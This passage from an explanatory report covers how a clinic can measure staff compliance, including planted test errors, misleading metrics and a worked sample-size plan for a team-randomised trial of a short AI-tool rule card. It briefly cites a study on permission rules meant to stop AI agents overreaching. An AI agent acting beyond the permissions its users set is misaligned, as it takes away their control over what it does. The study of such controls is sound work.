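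The planted errors must be believable. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that the false images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make threat image projection less effective. An appointment on 31 June, a date that doesn't exist, would be a similarly poor test of a receptionist. More importantly, the clinic's system must stop every planted letter before it reaches a patient, even if nobody notices the error.

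The clinic shouldn't judge one person on a few planted errors. A receptionist who catches 12 out of 20 scores 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

### Figures that can mislead

The share of staff who have completed training is the easiest figure to collect, but it shows only that they finished a course. At the Californian health organisation that tested phishing training, how recently employees had taken the yearly course made no clear difference to how often they clicked on phishing links.

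Test scores depend on how hard the test is, just as phishing click rates depend on the lure. If the clinic plants obvious errors in June and subtle ones in December, staff will appear to get worse. It could avoid this by preparing one set of errors in advance and choosing from it at random each time.

Incident reports can fall because staff report a smaller share of incidents. Suppose the clinic has 40 incidents in both January and June. Staff report 30% of them in January, then see a colleague punished and report only 10% in June. Reports drop from 12 to 4, although the clinic is no safer. Reports can also rise after good training, because staff recognise more mistakes. Sam should compare the reports with a measure that doesn't depend on staff admitting mistakes, such as an audit.

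A lack of complaints doesn't show that staff are following the rules. Among submissions that researchers had approved or rejected, Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 in which a Prolific worker got help from ChatGPT although the study's instructions prohibited AI. The researchers running the studies approved and paid for all 60.

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. In the Israeli hospital, an infection control nurse gave staff personal feedback straight after watching them, with an emphasis on sterile technique. Overall compliance, measured by camera, was 41.5% before the feedback and 42.0% afterwards. But hand-cleaning before sterile procedures rose from 13% to 52%, while hand-cleaning before touching a patient fell from 55% to 33%. These percentages are based on small numbers, and the later measurements took place partly during the COVID-19 pandemic. But staff may have focused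 more on what the nurse emphasised and less on the rest, which would fit the idea of a compliance budget. The clinic should report its data-entry and checking rates separately, so that a rise in one doesn't hide a fall in the other.

### A trial of the card

No published trial appears to have compared a short-rule card with a policy for AI tools. The nearest study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which assigned participants to different ways of controlling an AI agent in an imagined scenario. Participants who could write permission rules in advance set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", which put off the decision. They were setting limits for their own agent, not following an employer's rules.

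A large employer, such as a group of hospitals, could run a controlled trial in which all staff keep the detailed policy and half also get the card of short rules. This wouldn't show whether a card could replace a policy, but most employers need the policy anyway and only have to decide whether to add to it.

The employer should assign whole teams at random, as the Basel researchers did with wards. On the day some teams get the card, the others should get a policy reminder that takes as long to read. Otherwise, any benefit might come from being reminded rather than from the card itself.

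The main outcome could be the share of staff who put patient data into an unapproved tool on a work device at least once in three months. The employer would measure it with the same logs in both groups, and whoever judges doubtful cases shouldn't know which group a team belongs to. Three months should be long enough for the novelty of the card to wear off.

Suppose 20% of staff break the rule under the policy alone, and the employer wants to be able to detect a fall to 14%. The calculation has four steps.

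1. **Choose the risks of a wrong answer.** A 5% significance level means that, if the card does nothing, the trial has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. A power of 80% means that, if the card really reduces violations to 14%, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84.
2. **Work out how many people each group would need if everyone acted independently.** The formula multiplies the square of those two numbers' sum by the variation within the groups, and divides by the square of the difference: (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ (0.20 − 0.14)². The result is about 611 people.
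3. **Allow for teams.** Colleagues share a manager, a workload and habits, so 20 people from one team provide less information than 20 strangers. The intra-team correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the group has to be 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large. Each team of 20 is then worth only about ten independent people.
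4. **Convert people into teams.** 611 × 1.95 is about 1,191 people. Divided into teams of 20, that makes 60 teams per group, or 120 teams and 2,400 staff altogether.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Teams per group |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 60 |
| The intra-team correlation is 0.10 | 89 |
| The logs miss half of the people who break the rule | 132 |
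| The card reduces violations only to 17% | 256 |

If the logs miss half of the people who break the rule, the trial has to detect a fall in recorded rule-breaking from 10% to 7% instead of from 20% to 14%, which requires more than twice as many teams. Improving the logs before the trial could therefore be much cheaper than recruiting more hospitals.

Better logs of work computers still wouldn't show what staff do on their own phones. If the card led staff to break the rules on their phones instead, the trial would record an improvement. A list experiment at the end could detect a large shift to phones, but even with 2,400 people, it would be too imprecise to detect a shift of six percentage points.

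The employer should publish its outcome and analysis plan before the trial begins. Some teams may never put the card on their desks, just as many wards in the British hand-hygiene trial never carried out the programme, but the employer should still analyse every team in the group it was assigned to. The comparison would then measure the effect of handing out cards in ordinary workplaces, which is probably smaller than the effect of the card on teams that use it.
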